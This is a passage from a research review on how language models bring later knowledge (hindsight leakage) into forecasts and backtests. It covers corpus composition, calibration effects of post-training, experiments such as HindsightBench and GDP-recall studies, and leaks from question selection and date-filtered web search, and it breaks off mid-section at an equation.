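The size of these effects depends on how much of the training text comes from people who already knew the outcome. Surveys of web corpora don't measure this directly, but some sort pages by format. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, labelled the pages in a 200-billion-token corpus using a small classifier trained to match a larger model's labels. They also calculated how the mix would change under two popular quality filters, which developers use to choose training pages. FineWeb-Edu selects for educational pages, and DCLM-fasttext selects for pages that resemble a reference set consisting mostly of GPT-4 conversations.

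| Format | Whole corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Nonfiction writing | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |

Before filtering, there is more than twice as much news as knowledge articles (encyclopedia-style pages). After FineWeb-Edu filtering, the proportions are reversed. Filtering for quality may therefore raise the share of text that looks back on events, although a page's format is a poor proxy for whether it does. Many knowledge articles cover topics such as photosynthesis, which have no outcome, and match reports count as news even though their writers knew the result.

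Dates don't reliably show whether a page was written with hindsight either. According to *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), most of the corpora it examined record when a page was collected, not when it was written. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) estimated when a million pages from C4, a widely used web corpus, were written by looking up when the Internet Archive first indexed them. About 92% appeared to date from 2011 to 2019, with a long tail of older pages. However, the Archive had indexed only about 65% of the corpus's pages, sometimes many months after they appeared. Even an exact date would not be enough, because a page from 2015 could be a retrospective on the 2008 financial crisis or a forecast for 2016.

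Corpora do contain plenty of text written before the outcome. *Infini-News* (2026) gives access to 1.3 billion news articles from an archive that has collected them continuously since August 2016. *Dated Data* (2024) found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama, another training corpus, were versions from before 2023. Old web crawls had preserved these versions, and they outnumbered newer ones even though RedPajama also includes a direct copy of Wikipedia. A model may therefore be trained on the version of an article from before a disaster as well as the version that explains it.

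The mix of web text also varies from year to year. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found shifts in vocabulary, syntax and topics across web crawls from 2013 to 2025, with sharp trends in the later years that are consistent with a growing amount of text from language models. If those models already overstate how foreseeable events are, models trained on their output could learn to do the same, but this is speculation.

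### Can a model tell a forecast from a history?

The strongest objection to both derivations is that they pool all the texts. Log loss rewards a model for using all the preceding text to predict the next token, including clues about when and why someone wrote the page. An election preview and a history of the same election can contain the same facts, but a good model should assign different probabilities to their continuations. If a question reads like a forecast, the relevant q is the frequency in texts that read like forecasts, and histories might have little influence on the answer.

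Some of those texts contain explicit probabilities. Paleka and colleagues point to a question on the prediction site Manifold Markets about whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023. They see this as a problem because a model that copies the market's price can appear to match human forecasters. But old forecasts and prices could also teach a model how uncertain people were at the time, which retrospective accounts tend to leave out.

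Contemporaneous text would reduce the distortion even if the model couldn't distinguish it from retrospective text. In the crisis example, suppose that writers produced half of the accounts before anyone knew the outcome, mentioned the sign in half of the cases where it was present, and later added only the result. The sign would then appear in 21% of all accounts of crises and 4.5% of accounts of quiet periods. The ratio between these falls from 18 to 4.7, and the probability of a crisis after seeing the sign falls from 67% to 34%. That is still almost double the true 18%, which a model could reach if it separated the two kinds of text perfectly.

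How well models separate them is uncertain. Documents often lack explicit dates. In yearly Wikipedia collections assembled for *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026), fewer than 2.5% of documents mentioned the year of their collection. But the same paper trained a search model to prefer documents from a given time and attributes the model's success to changes in content, so a page's content can indicate its period even when the page gives no date.

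A model can also identify the period of a text more easily than it can discard what it learned about later events. Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues (2024), in *Time Machine GPT*, took a small model trained on text up to 2022 and trained it further on text from earlier years. It still assigned higher probabilities to the word "COVID-19", and to the names of national leaders who had not yet taken office, than models trained only on text from the time did.

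### Post-training and stated percentages

People who use a model as a forecaster usually ask an assistant for a percentage. The theory concerns the probabilities that base models assign to tokens, so both the kind of model and the kind of probability are different. Log loss rewards a base model for predicting when people write "70%", as it does for any other text, whether or not those people are right.

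Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured both steps on six pairs of base and post-trained models, using multiple-choice questions from the knowledge test MMLU. When they took probabilities directly from the answer tokens, the average expected calibration error was 0.06 for the base models and 0.22 for the post-trained models in their usual chat format, although the post-trained models were more accurate (73% versus 68%). When the researchers instead asked the models to state a percentage for each of the four options, the average errors rose to 0.39 and 0.61, respectively. A base model's stated percentages can therefore be poorly calibrated even when its token probabilities are well calibrated.

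Post-training can also worsen calibration for reasons unrelated to hindsight, probably in part because it often replaces log loss with a reward for answers that people or automatic graders prefer. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model and found that the version trained on preferences was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version trained further with log loss were better calibrated. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) add that most popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who optimise for them encourage confident guessing.

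Post-training doesn't shift every model's stated probabilities in the same direction. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked models for the probability that a plan would succeed and, separately, the probability that it would fail, then measured how far the sum of the two answers exceeded 100%. Post-training lowered this figure by 6 to 16 points in all five pairs of Qwen models and raised it by 15 to 41 points in all four pairs of Llama models. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive figure optimism, but a total above 100% doesn't show which answer is too high, so their results are better evidence that post-training changes stated probabilities than that it makes models overestimate the chance of success.

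Training after pretraining can also improve a model's probabilities. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), training a model on the outcomes of real forecasting questions made its forecasts more accurate and better calibrated. Because later training can change calibration in either direction, an assistant's overconfidence is weak evidence of hindsight leakage, and good calibration doesn't prove that its base model was free of leakage.

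### Telling the three effects apart

Outcome recall, period association and overstated foreseeability can all make a model overconfident about a past event, but they lead to different predictions in other conditions.

| Condition | Outcome recall | Period association | Overstated foreseeability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the knowledge cutoff | Disappears | Disappears | Remains |
| Invented events with an asserted date | Absent | Changes with the date | Same at every date |
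| Base model, before post-training | Present | Present | Present |
| Day-by-day text in place of retrospective accounts, same cutoff | Mostly remains | Mostly remains | Shrinks |

The simplest test for outcome recall is to compare a model's answers before and after its training cutoff. Gao and colleagues repeated their Kodak question to Llama 3.3 for many other companies and dates. The average probability of an answer other than "unknown" was clearly above zero for the years in the model's training text and fell to almost zero in the year after its December 2023 cutoff, as expected if the model was recalling outcomes. Recall can't explain overconfidence that continues past the cutoff. Overstated foreseeability could, but so could post-training.

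Researchers can isolate period association by changing only the stated year in a description of an invented company. The model has no outcome to recall for that company, so if pandemic risk appears in its forecast when the year changes from 2019 to 2020, the date must be the cause. Real events are less suitable, because a model may recognise one from other details even when the stated date is wrong.

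Comparing base models with assistants helps rule out post-training as the cause, but it doesn't separate the three effects, since all of them come from the training text. The comparison is also imperfect because post-training can introduce later knowledge. *DatedGPT* (2026) notes that the example answers used in post-training, which come from human annotators or newer models, may contain information from after the intended cutoff.

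Changing the training text would be the most direct test of overstated foreseeability, but an earlier cutoff alone isn't enough. A dated-text model with a 2015 cutoff can't recall what happened in 2016, but its training text includes years of explanations of why the 2008 crisis was bound to happen. A researcher would have to keep the cutoff fixed and replace these explanations with text written before the outcome and bare reports of the result. The model's recall of outcomes should then largely survive, because the bare reports include them, but its excessive weight on warning signs should shrink.

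Selective reporting would remain a problem even after this change, because day-by-day news also favours things that happen. One way to separate its effect from that of overstated foreseeability is to state the event's true base rate in the question. Every model repeated the base rate on Cho and Koshiyama's control questions, which stated it. A model misled only by selective reporting should therefore give a sensible answer once the question states that crises follow 10% of the time, but a model that had learned to exaggerate the warning sign's importance would still jump from 10% to 67% when the question mentions the sign.

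## Do models bring later knowledge into judgements about the past?

Researchers have found that models bring later knowledge into judgements about the past in tasks involving earnings calls, elections, economic statistics and market forecasts. It is harder to tell whether a model recalled the outcome itself or drew on what people later wrote about the period.

### Events nobody could have foreseen

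Sarkar and Vafa chose events that nobody could have predicted from the information available at the time, to separate memory from skill. If a model gets such events right much more often than chance, later knowledge must have entered its answers, but a model that doesn't may still use later knowledge elsewhere.

The pandemic is one such event, and Llama 2's mentions of it in answers about 2019 earnings calls are probably period association in most cases. Their frequency doesn't establish how much the pandemic affected the model's judgement of a company. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) offers a way to measure this for forecasts that come with reasons. The method splits the stated reasons into separate claims, estimates how much each claim contributed to the decision, and calculates the share of the total that came from claims relying on later knowledge. It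 covers only the reasons a model writes down.

Evidence from close elections comes nearer to showing outcome recall. Sarkar and Vafa used 732 contested races from the five US House elections between 2014 and 2022, all with Ballotpedia biographies of both leading candidates. They gave each pair of biographies to the base version of Llama 2, told it to use only information from before election day, and asked which candidate was more likely to win. In races with victory margins of 0.5% to 2%, the model named the winner 70–80% of the time, although social scientists often treat very close elections as natural experiments in which chance decides the winner.

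Period association can't easily explain this result, because knowing that one party did well that year doesn't help much to predict who won a race that split almost evenly. But the result may not depend on the model's own memory either. The paper doesn't describe removing later material from the biographies, and a page downloaded years after an election may mention that the candidate took office. The November 2022 races came after the base model's September 2022 cutoff, so accuracy on them could have helped to show whether memory was involved, but the paper doesn't report it separately.

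Another approach is to hide the names that might prompt a memory. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) did this with 2,554 claims that fact-checkers had already judged true or false. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B model judged each claim from its own knowledge, once as written and once with placeholders instead of names. Hiding the names reduced the share of true claims that the model accepted from 42% to 13%. Overall accuracy fell only from 71% to 68%, because most of the claims were false and the model now rejected more of the false ones.

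Lu and Setiawan interpret the drop as a sign of memorised outcomes, and a control model with an earlier cutoff moved in the opposite direction. But placeholders also destroy ordinary meaning. For example, the claim that Russia had developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19 became a claim that some place had developed a vaccine to fight some person, because the software mislabelled the disease as a person. The model's probability that the claim was true fell from 1.00 to 0.00, but this is weak evidence of hindsight because nobody could have verified the second version.

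Models can also infer names and dates that have been removed from a text. When Sarkar and Vafa removed years and months from 1,000 earnings calls from 2003 to 2022, GPT-4's guesses at the year had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual years. It also identified the company in 70% of calls with the company's name removed.

### Measuring memory with a name and a date

Gao and colleagues measure memory more directly, with questions like the one about Kodak's share price, which contain nothing to reason from. They add up the probabilities of the two answers other than "unknown" and call the total the model's lookahead propensity:

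LAP = P(up) + P(down)

A value near 1, as in the Kodak case, means the model commits to a direction, and a value near 0 means it answers "unknown".

Across all the companies and dates from 2012 to 2023, lookahead propensity tended towards the extremes. The model put nearly all its probability on "unknown" in about 42% of cases, and the lookahead propensity was at least 0.95 in about 23%.

The model gave confident answers much less often when asked whether a company's capital spending had risen or fallen in a given quarter. Even for quarters before the cutoff, 96% of the values were below 0.2. Exceptions included Amazon's rapid expansion in the third quarter of 2020, where the model gave "increase" a probability of about 0.97.

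Lookahead propensity measures how strongly a model commits to an answer, whether or not the answer is correct. Through period association, a model might answer "down" for any company in March 2020 just because it knows that markets crashed that month. So Gao and colleagues also tested whether the direction of the model's answer, P(up) − P(down), predicted the actual share return. A rise from 0 to 1 in this difference went with a return 0.26 percentage points higher, and the effect came from cases with high lookahead propensity.

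The regression includes a separate term for each date, which absorbs anything that moved the whole market that day, so the model must have known something about particular companies. This suggests outcome recall, although the model could instead have known how an industry did at the time. But the effect is small. Individual shares often move by a percentage point or more in a day, so a model that remembered each movement would show a much larger difference. Many of its confident answers were probably guesses.

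A model may also have a memory and not use it when it has a headline to read. Gao and colleagues represent this possibility with a simple equation:

forecast = μ + γLε

Here μ and ε are the predictable and unpredictable parts of the outcome, as in the definition of lookahead bias. L is how much of the outcome the model has memorised, measured by lookahead propensity, and γ is how much of that memory enters the forecast. Memory has no effect on the forecast if γ is zero, however high L is. If γ is positive, forecasts should be more accurate where L is high.

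The expected relationship appeared both in forecasts of share returns from news headlines and in forecasts of capital spending from earnings calls. In both cases it was no longer significant after the cutoff. This last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because lookahead propensity was practically zero for every event after the cutoff, so it hardly varied. The main result could also arise because heavily reported companies are both easier to remember and easier to forecast.

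### Blurred memories of economic growth

Statisticians revise official figures for gross domestic product (GDP) after first publishing them, as they receive more data, so researchers can check which version of a figure a model recalls. In *Total Recall?*, a US Federal Reserve staff working paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 for quarterly GDP growth, sometimes as first published and sometimes after all revisions. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers.

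The model's answers blended the first published figures with the revised ones. For 1980 to 2019, the weighted average that best matched its "first published" figures was 66% the real first figure and 34% the revised one. For its revised figures, the weights were 41% and 59%. If growth of 2% were later revised to 3%, for example, the first weighting would give about 2.3%. A forecast that starts from that number uses some information from the revision, which no forecaster could have had at the time.

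This is a blurred form of outcome recall, since it concerns a specific figure rather than the general character of a period. Crane and colleagues suggest it happens because much of the training text has no clear date, so a model can't always learn which version of GDP a passage is discussing.

They also tested whether the model's estimates reflected knowledge of the following quarter, by checking whether its estimate for one quarter was higher when growth in the next quarter beat professional forecasts. After they controlled for current and past growth, it was higher both in 1960–1989 and in 1990–2024 without 2020. But they found no significant relationship over the whole period, or in a simpler test without the controls, and they call the evidence preliminary.

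In another test, they asked the model to imagine itself on a particular day and name the latest month for which a statistic had come out. They did this for 13 statistics on each day of a 60-week period starting in January 2014. On 20.2% of days, most of the model's answers for at least one statistic cited data that did not exist yet. Each statistic had this problem on fewer than 7% of days, but the errors fell on different days, so the combined share was higher.

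Many of these errors look like mistakes about when data were released. In early January 2015, the model treated the December jobs report as already published, but it came out on January 9. Such reports usually come out in the first week of the month. The model also often cited old data when newer data were available. A wrong release date leaks later information only if the model can also supply the figure that had not yet been published.

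### Old weather and modern expectations

Period association is easier to isolate in tasks where there is no outcome a model could plausibly recall. In *Who Warmed the Archives?*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) gave six models 702 passages about the weather, mostly in German, dating from 1500 to 2000. The models had to estimate how warm the month had been for its time, on a scale from −3 to +3, and the researchers compared the estimates with an index compiled by climate historians.

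All six models gave estimates that were too cold on average for the years before 1800 and too warm for those after. The error rose by 0.13 to 0.34 points per century, depending on the model. When Creanga and Dinu removed explicit years and calendar phrases and retested four of the models, the trend hardly changed.

They conclude that the models apply a present-day expectation of warmth without working out when a passage was written. But an expectation applied equally to every passage would produce the same error in every century. Removing the dates also leaves the old spellings in place, so the models may still recognise the period and draw on what people now know about its climate. Either way, the effect is weak, as the year explains only about 1–5% of the variation in the errors.

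### A crisis under the wrong date

Changing the date while keeping the data the same is a more controlled test. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) compared three models' forecasts of interest rates, inflation and growth under real and fake dates. Across eleven dates between May 2015 and November 2017, the real-date and fake-date forecasts differed significantly in 88 of 99 comparisons. The date clearly affected the forecasts, but these differences alone don't show that the real date moved them closer to what happened.

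Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, used false dates that have a history of their own. The benchmark contains 258 monthly snapshots of the US economy from January 2005 to June 2026, each with only the figures published by that time. For every snapshot, a model writes eight short hypotheses about the market, each with a predicted direction. There are four versions of the prompt:

- Date shown: the snapshot with its date and other context that helps to identify the period.
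- Date only: the snapshot with its date but without that context.
- Date removed: the snapshot with neither.
- Wrong date: the true data with a date 66 months away from the real one.

Jia then compared 11 crisis months with the 36 months of three calm years, 2013, 2014 and 2017. The crisis months are September 2008 to February 2009, March and April 2020, and June, September and October 2022. The main measure is the share of bearish calls (predictions of a fall) in crisis months minus their share in calm months.

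The data from late 2008 were bad, so a gap between the two could appear without hindsight. But the date-only and date-removed prompts contain the same data, so subtracting one gap from the other leaves the effect of the date. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, this effect was 38 percentage points. For months after a model's training cutoff, where hindsight wasn't possible, adding the date changed the share of bearish calls by at most about 7 points in any model tested.

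The wrong-date prompt puts a false date on the data, so that the date and the data point to different answers. For example, a shift of 66 months could label data from the calm September of 2014 as March 2020. Jia calculated the gap twice from the same answers, sorting them first by the false date and then by the true one, and subtracted the second gap from the first. The difference would be negative for a model that followed the data and positive for one that followed the date. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it was +49.5 points.

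In the models with the largest effects, 86–100% of answers mentioned the false year, and up to 77% referred to recognisable events from it. The false date therefore led these models to apply the crisis story to data that didn't match it. The season can't explain this, because shifting the date by exactly six years, which keeps the calendar month the same, also gave a positive effect (16.6 points).

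The table gives both effects in percentage points. The last column shows how often the model named the right year when it saw a snapshot, with its date removed, from before the model's cutoff.

| Model | Generation | Effect of the date | Effect of a false date | Right year from undated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | +21.5 | +16.1 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2026 | +32.6 | +45.0 | 95% |
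| Kimi-K2.6 | 2026 | +33.2 | +38.5 | not measurable |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 2026 | +23.7 | +34.6 | 26% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2026 | +19.3 | +18.1 | 9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | +14.4 | +18.7 | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | +38.3 | +49.5 | 20% |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 2025 | +41.6 | +30.9 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | +25.6 | +31.1 | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | +16.7 | +24.2 | 96% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2025 | +6.3 (not significant) | +1.6 (not significant) | 18% |
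| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | −4.7 (not significant) | +0.8 (not significant) | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | +5.6 (not significant) | +7.6 (not significant) | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2024 | not measurable | not measurable | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2024 | −9.6 (not significant) | not measurable | not measurable |

Both effects were significant in all six models from 2026, in four of the five from 2025 and in none of the three from 2024 for which Jia could measure the effect of the date. The evidence for 2024 is thin because all the models from that year are Meta's, and the smaller ones recalled the direction of past outcomes no better than chance. The negative result therefore rests mainly on Llama 3.1 70B, which did recall outcomes.

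Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B come from the same family and use about 3 billion parameters at a time, but only the newer one responded to the date, so size doesn't explain the pattern. But newer models also have later training text. The effect appeared in every model with a measured cutoff of May 2024 or later and in none with a cutoff of April 2024 or earlier. Jia doubts that one more month of text could produce the whole effect but concludes that it's impossible to tell from the data whether the text or some change in training is responsible.

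### Why this need not be recall of the outcome

A model that makes bearish calls for a date in 2008 may recall that shares fell, or it may just associate 2008 with a crisis. Jia gives two reasons not to assume that the model is recalling the fall. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B recalled the direction of past outcomes better than chance, with hit rates of 68% and 67%, but the date had no significant effect on their calls. And in four models that Jia examined more closely, dates whose outcomes the model readily recalled produced more bearish calls only if they were also part of a crisis.

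The choice of crisis months is another reason to treat *HindsightBench* as better evidence of period association than of outcome recall. US share prices rose in the months after April 2020 and October 2022, so a model that remembered what happened next would have had reason to be optimistic on those dates. *HindsightBench* also suggests that period association could make some forecasts worse, since a gloomy story about a period can lead a model to expect the wrong outcome.

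The measured effect of the date is probably too low for some models, because they can still recognise the period without it. GPT-5.5 named the right year for every undated snapshot from before its cutoff, so it may have used its knowledge of the period in those answers too. For GPT-5.4-mini, the other identifying context added 19.4 points to the gap, more than the date did.

When Jia ran Qwen3.6-27B at higher numerical precision, the effect of the date fell from 19.3 points to 5.6, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The effect of a false date was much more stable, at 15.4 points. In a smaller test on US government bond yields, the date had a significant effect on all three models, and a false date had one on two of them. The models weren't asked for probabilities in any of these tests, so the results can't show whether the date also makes a model overconfident.

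Ye (2026), in *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents*, also found that a model can remember later information without using it in the expected way. DeepSeek v4-flash recalled companies' later revenue to within 5% in about 84% of queries, and a Qwen model did so in 49%. Ye then asked each model to investigate which of two companies would grow faster, using only filings from before the as-of date. The filings sometimes had the real company names and sometimes invented identifiers.

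If memory guided the search, the real names should have drawn the models towards the company whose future they remembered better. Neither model behaved this way, and DeepSeek shifted its attention towards the other company, for reasons that remain unclear. DeepSeek was also no more accurate with the real names, scoring 29 out of 48 in both conditions. But it could identify 79% of the companies from short anonymised passages, so hiding the names did not rule out the use of memory. In a follow-up experiment, Ye put one company's actual future revenue in the prompt. This moved the final choices towards that company but had no clear effect on the search, so a test of only the search or only the final choices could miss a leak in the other.

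### Comparing with models that cannot know

Many tests for leakage compare a model's results before and after its cutoff, or compare them with chance. Both comparisons can mislead. Zhang and Stadie found that four leading models failed the before-and-after check even on questions that had all resolved after their cutoffs. Models know more about times close to their cutoff, so their forecasts can get worse further from it even if nothing has leaked. Zhang and Stadie proved that a backtest alone cannot separate this effect from leakage and real skill. It needs an outside reference, such as a matched control known to be free of leakage.

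Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, used dated-text models as that reference. They gave models only the date of a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked whether US GDP growth, as first published, was above or below 2%. They scored the answers by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

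Their main control was ChronoGPT, a family of small models with a version for each year-end from 1999 to 2024. Each question went to a version whose training had ended before the answer came out, and these versions together scored 0.48. But the version with a 2011 cutoff scored 0.60 on later quarters, whose results it could not have known, and 0.64 on all 100 quarters. A model may lean towards "above" for some years for reasons unrelated to the economy, and growth may happen to be strong in those years. So a score of 0.64, though above chance, is not good evidence of memory.

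The same problem ruined another of their tests, which gave models the date of a change in US interest rates and asked whether rates had gone up or down. Versions of DatedGPT, another family of dated-text models, scored 0.79 on changes that their training text could not have covered. Arunkumar and colleagues don't know why and draw no conclusion from the test.

On the GDP questions, seven ordinary models released in 2024 scored between 0.66 and 0.83. Six of them scored significantly higher than the ChronoGPT versions whose training text ended before the outcomes, even after a correction for seven comparisons. This is good evidence that the six retain some information about past growth, though most of them are also larger than ChronoGPT. The ChronoGPT version with a 2024 cutoff, whose training text runs past every outcome, scored only 0.64. No ordinary model scored significantly higher than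 that version after the correction, so it is unclear whether larger models retain more.

The test also can't show whether a model has learned a quarter's figure or only that the year was bad, because too few years contain both strong and weak quarters. The ordinary models could tell strong years from weak ones, but within a single year their scores fell to between 0.53 and 0.62 after the researchers removed any general preference for particular quarters, such as the fourth. None of these scores was significantly better than chance.

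Finding out which documents a model was trained on is no easier. One common method looks at the words in a document to which the model assigns the lowest probability, on the theory that even these should be fairly probable if the document was in the training data. When Arunkumar and colleagues applied this to Federal Reserve documents, the scores mostly reflected the period and type of document. They checked the method on OLMo 2, whose training corpus is searchable. Among documents of the same type and year, the method did not separate those in the corpus from those missing from it.

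In principle, comparing versions of one model that differ mainly in their cutoff could separate the effect of later text from the effect of model size. Each version should do better on outcomes published before its cutoff than on those published after it. For the five versions that could be tested, the difference in AUC ranged from −0.19 to +0.12, and no difference was distinguishable from zero.

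Those questions came from different periods, so Arunkumar and colleagues also compared neighbouring versions on the same questions, using only outcomes published between their two cutoffs. The later version did better in two of five comparisons. Each comparison had only 16 to 20 questions, and the narrowest confidence interval spanned 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the results can't show whether the small models learned a great deal about these outcomes from the extra years of text or nothing.

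## How much does later knowledge inflate forecasting scores?

Later knowledge can make a mediocre forecaster look excellent, but the effect varies widely between tests. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested a model on 93 questions. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.242 when it read only clean web pages and 0.108 when it read pages that leaked the outcomes. By contrast, the investment firm Bridgewater found that removing suspected leaks changed the score of its forecasting system, AIA Forecaster, by less than 0.001.

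Later knowledge can enter a backtest through the choice of questions, web search, or the weights the model learned in training. Researchers can check the questions and search results for leaks by reading them. They can't read the weights this way, so they have to estimate leakage from the weights using the model's forecasts.

### Questions chosen with hindsight

A backtest question can give away its own answer, because backtests use only questions with known answers and some questions can resolve early in only one direction. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be yes, because a no could not be known until 2040. Similarly, a backtest might include a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A model that knows it is being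 tested in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

Paleka and colleagues searched published datasets for questions whose answers can be inferred from the fact that they have already resolved. One dataset, from Halawi and colleagues, contains questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One was whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036, which could have resolved that early only if the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of the dataset's questions needed no forecasting for this reason. In another dataset, whose questions had all resolved by August 2024, at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew they had resolved by then.

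Shares of this size would have a modest effect on scores. If a model would otherwise average a Brier score of 0.2 on the affected questions, answering them all perfectly would lower its overall score by about 0.008 in the first dataset and 0.02 in the second. The model would also have to know or guess the date of the test, and Paleka and colleagues have no proof that any model exploited this.

A larger problem arises when researchers generate questions from news articles after the event. One dataset built this way includes a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would think to ask this unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in the dataset are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, though they call this judgement subjective.

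To measure how much such questions reveal about their answers, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 to answer them without any articles. The model could not have known the outcomes, yet it was right on more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions and up to 80% of the questions with four options, where guessing would score 50% and 25%. On questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, it scored only 55% and 59%. The small model was almost certainly using patterns in how the questions were written. When the researchers generated new four-option questions with a better model and improved instructions, the small model still scored 55% on them.

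Questions written afterwards can also omit subjects that have dropped out of the news. If a company closes early in 2025, journalists soon stop writing about it, so a dataset built from later news will rarely include a question about its revenue that autumn. Someone in 2024 could reasonably have asked that question, and the correct answer would have been zero. The resulting test contains too few unexpected failures like this one.

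Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if researchers could have confirmed every possible answer by the date of the test. This rule would exclude the questions about the Queen and Sudan, but not the one about the trash can.

### Search results from after the as-of date

Many forecasting systems search the web, and researchers try to keep a backtest fair by limiting the search to pages from before the as-of date. El Lahib and colleagues tested this filtering on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. They had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries per question and set Google's date filter to the day the question opened. They collected about 100 pages per question, then repeated the test with DuckDuckGo.

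OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b then rated how much each page leaked. A third of the pages from each search engine contained information from after the as-of date. Much of it was harmless, but most questions had at least one page with a serious leak.

| At least one page contained later information that... | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| concerned the topic | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| hinted at the answer | 94.1% | 96.1% |
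| strongly suggested the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| gave the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The model's ratings matched people's ratings on 76% of the 134 pages that both rated, and most of the rest differed by one level.

Some pages leaked later information because their owners had kept updating them. One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile database that was first published in 2017 but included launches up to 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose text contained no later information, but a list of related stories beside it included a launch in December 2023. Checking the date printed on a page doesn't solve the problem. A page about NATO was marked as last updated in 2020 but included the fact that Finland had joined in 2023.

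A page can leak an answer by omission. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024, the search returned a timeline of their conflicts from 1951 to 2025 that included no such war. A filter that checks for statements about the outcome would probably miss the leak.

Leakage was more common for older as-of dates, probably because the pages had had more time to change. On Google, about 46% of pages for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

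The fall in the Brier score from 0.242 to 0.108 overstates the effect on a typical backtest. All 93 questions had at least one page that gave the answer, and the model read only the pages with serious leaks, an average of 4.8 per question. A real forecaster would have found those pages among dozens of clean ones. If the score fell by the full 0.134 on 41% of questions and didn't change on the rest, the average would fall by about 0.055. The model scored 0.244 with no pages, so the clean pages made almost no difference, and nearly all the apparent benefit of search in this experiment came from leaks.

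### A forecaster that passed its own check

*AIA Forecaster* used a language model to flag search results that seemed to contain later information. A manual check of 502 results found 25 real leaks. The model had caught 16 of them, but it had also flagged 65 clean results. From this audit, the paper estimated that about 1.65% of all search results leaked later information.

That percentage is not comparable with the 41% of questions for which Google returned the answer, because one forecast can draw on many search results. Even a low rate per result can therefore affect many forecasts. If a forecast used 50 results and each had an independent 1.65% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 56%.

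When the developers removed everything the model had flagged as a leak, the Brier score on ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly adds new questions, worsened only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. They also replaced the forecast with 50% for every question that had at least five flags, which raised the score to 0.1166. The model missed about a third of the leaks in the hand-checked sample, but if leaks were an important source of the system's accuracy, removing most of them should have worsened the score more.

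A small live test gave a similar result. On 64 prediction-market questions that were still open when the system made its forecasts, search improved its score from 0.361 to 0.100, compared with 0.111 for the market prices. No page could have leaked those outcomes, so search can provide a large, legitimate benefit.

These findings are compatible with the audit of Google. *AIA Forecaster* used other search services and a collection of high-quality news, and its benchmark questions were recent, so pages had little time to change. Its results therefore support that search system rather than date filters in general.

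### A frozen archive

*Hindcast* has models answer Polymarket questions by searching an archive instead of the live web. The archive holds about 221,000 Reddit posts and 18 million comments from January 2024 to January 2026, in monthly copies that don't change. Searches return only text written before the as-of date. All nine models tested came out before the test period, so their weights could not contain the outcomes either.

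Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B improved most in relative terms, from 0.234 to 0.179. This shows that search can help without leaking later information, but the way the researchers chose the questions probably exaggerates the benefit.

The test includes only questions for which an automated check found strong evidence in the archive for the actual outcome. A question on which Reddit users had confidently backed the wrong outcome would have failed this check. The test therefore uses hindsight to select questions on which the available evidence was helpful, even though no individual post comes from the future. Choosing questions by how much people discussed them, whichever side they favoured, would avoid this.

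Even with this advantage, search made some forecasts worse. Many entertainment questions asked whether a particular song would top the US chart that week, and the correct answer was nearly always no. Models usually answered no without search, but often switched to yes when their searches turned up fans' enthusiasm for the song.

### Why a worse score after the cutoff doesn't prove leakage

The usual check for leakage through the weights is to compare a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. To show how this comparison can mislead, Zhang and Stadie applied it to five models using only questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half, although neither half could have leaked.

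They measured how much each forecast improved on the crowd's forecast for the same question:

s = (c − Y)² − (P − Y)²

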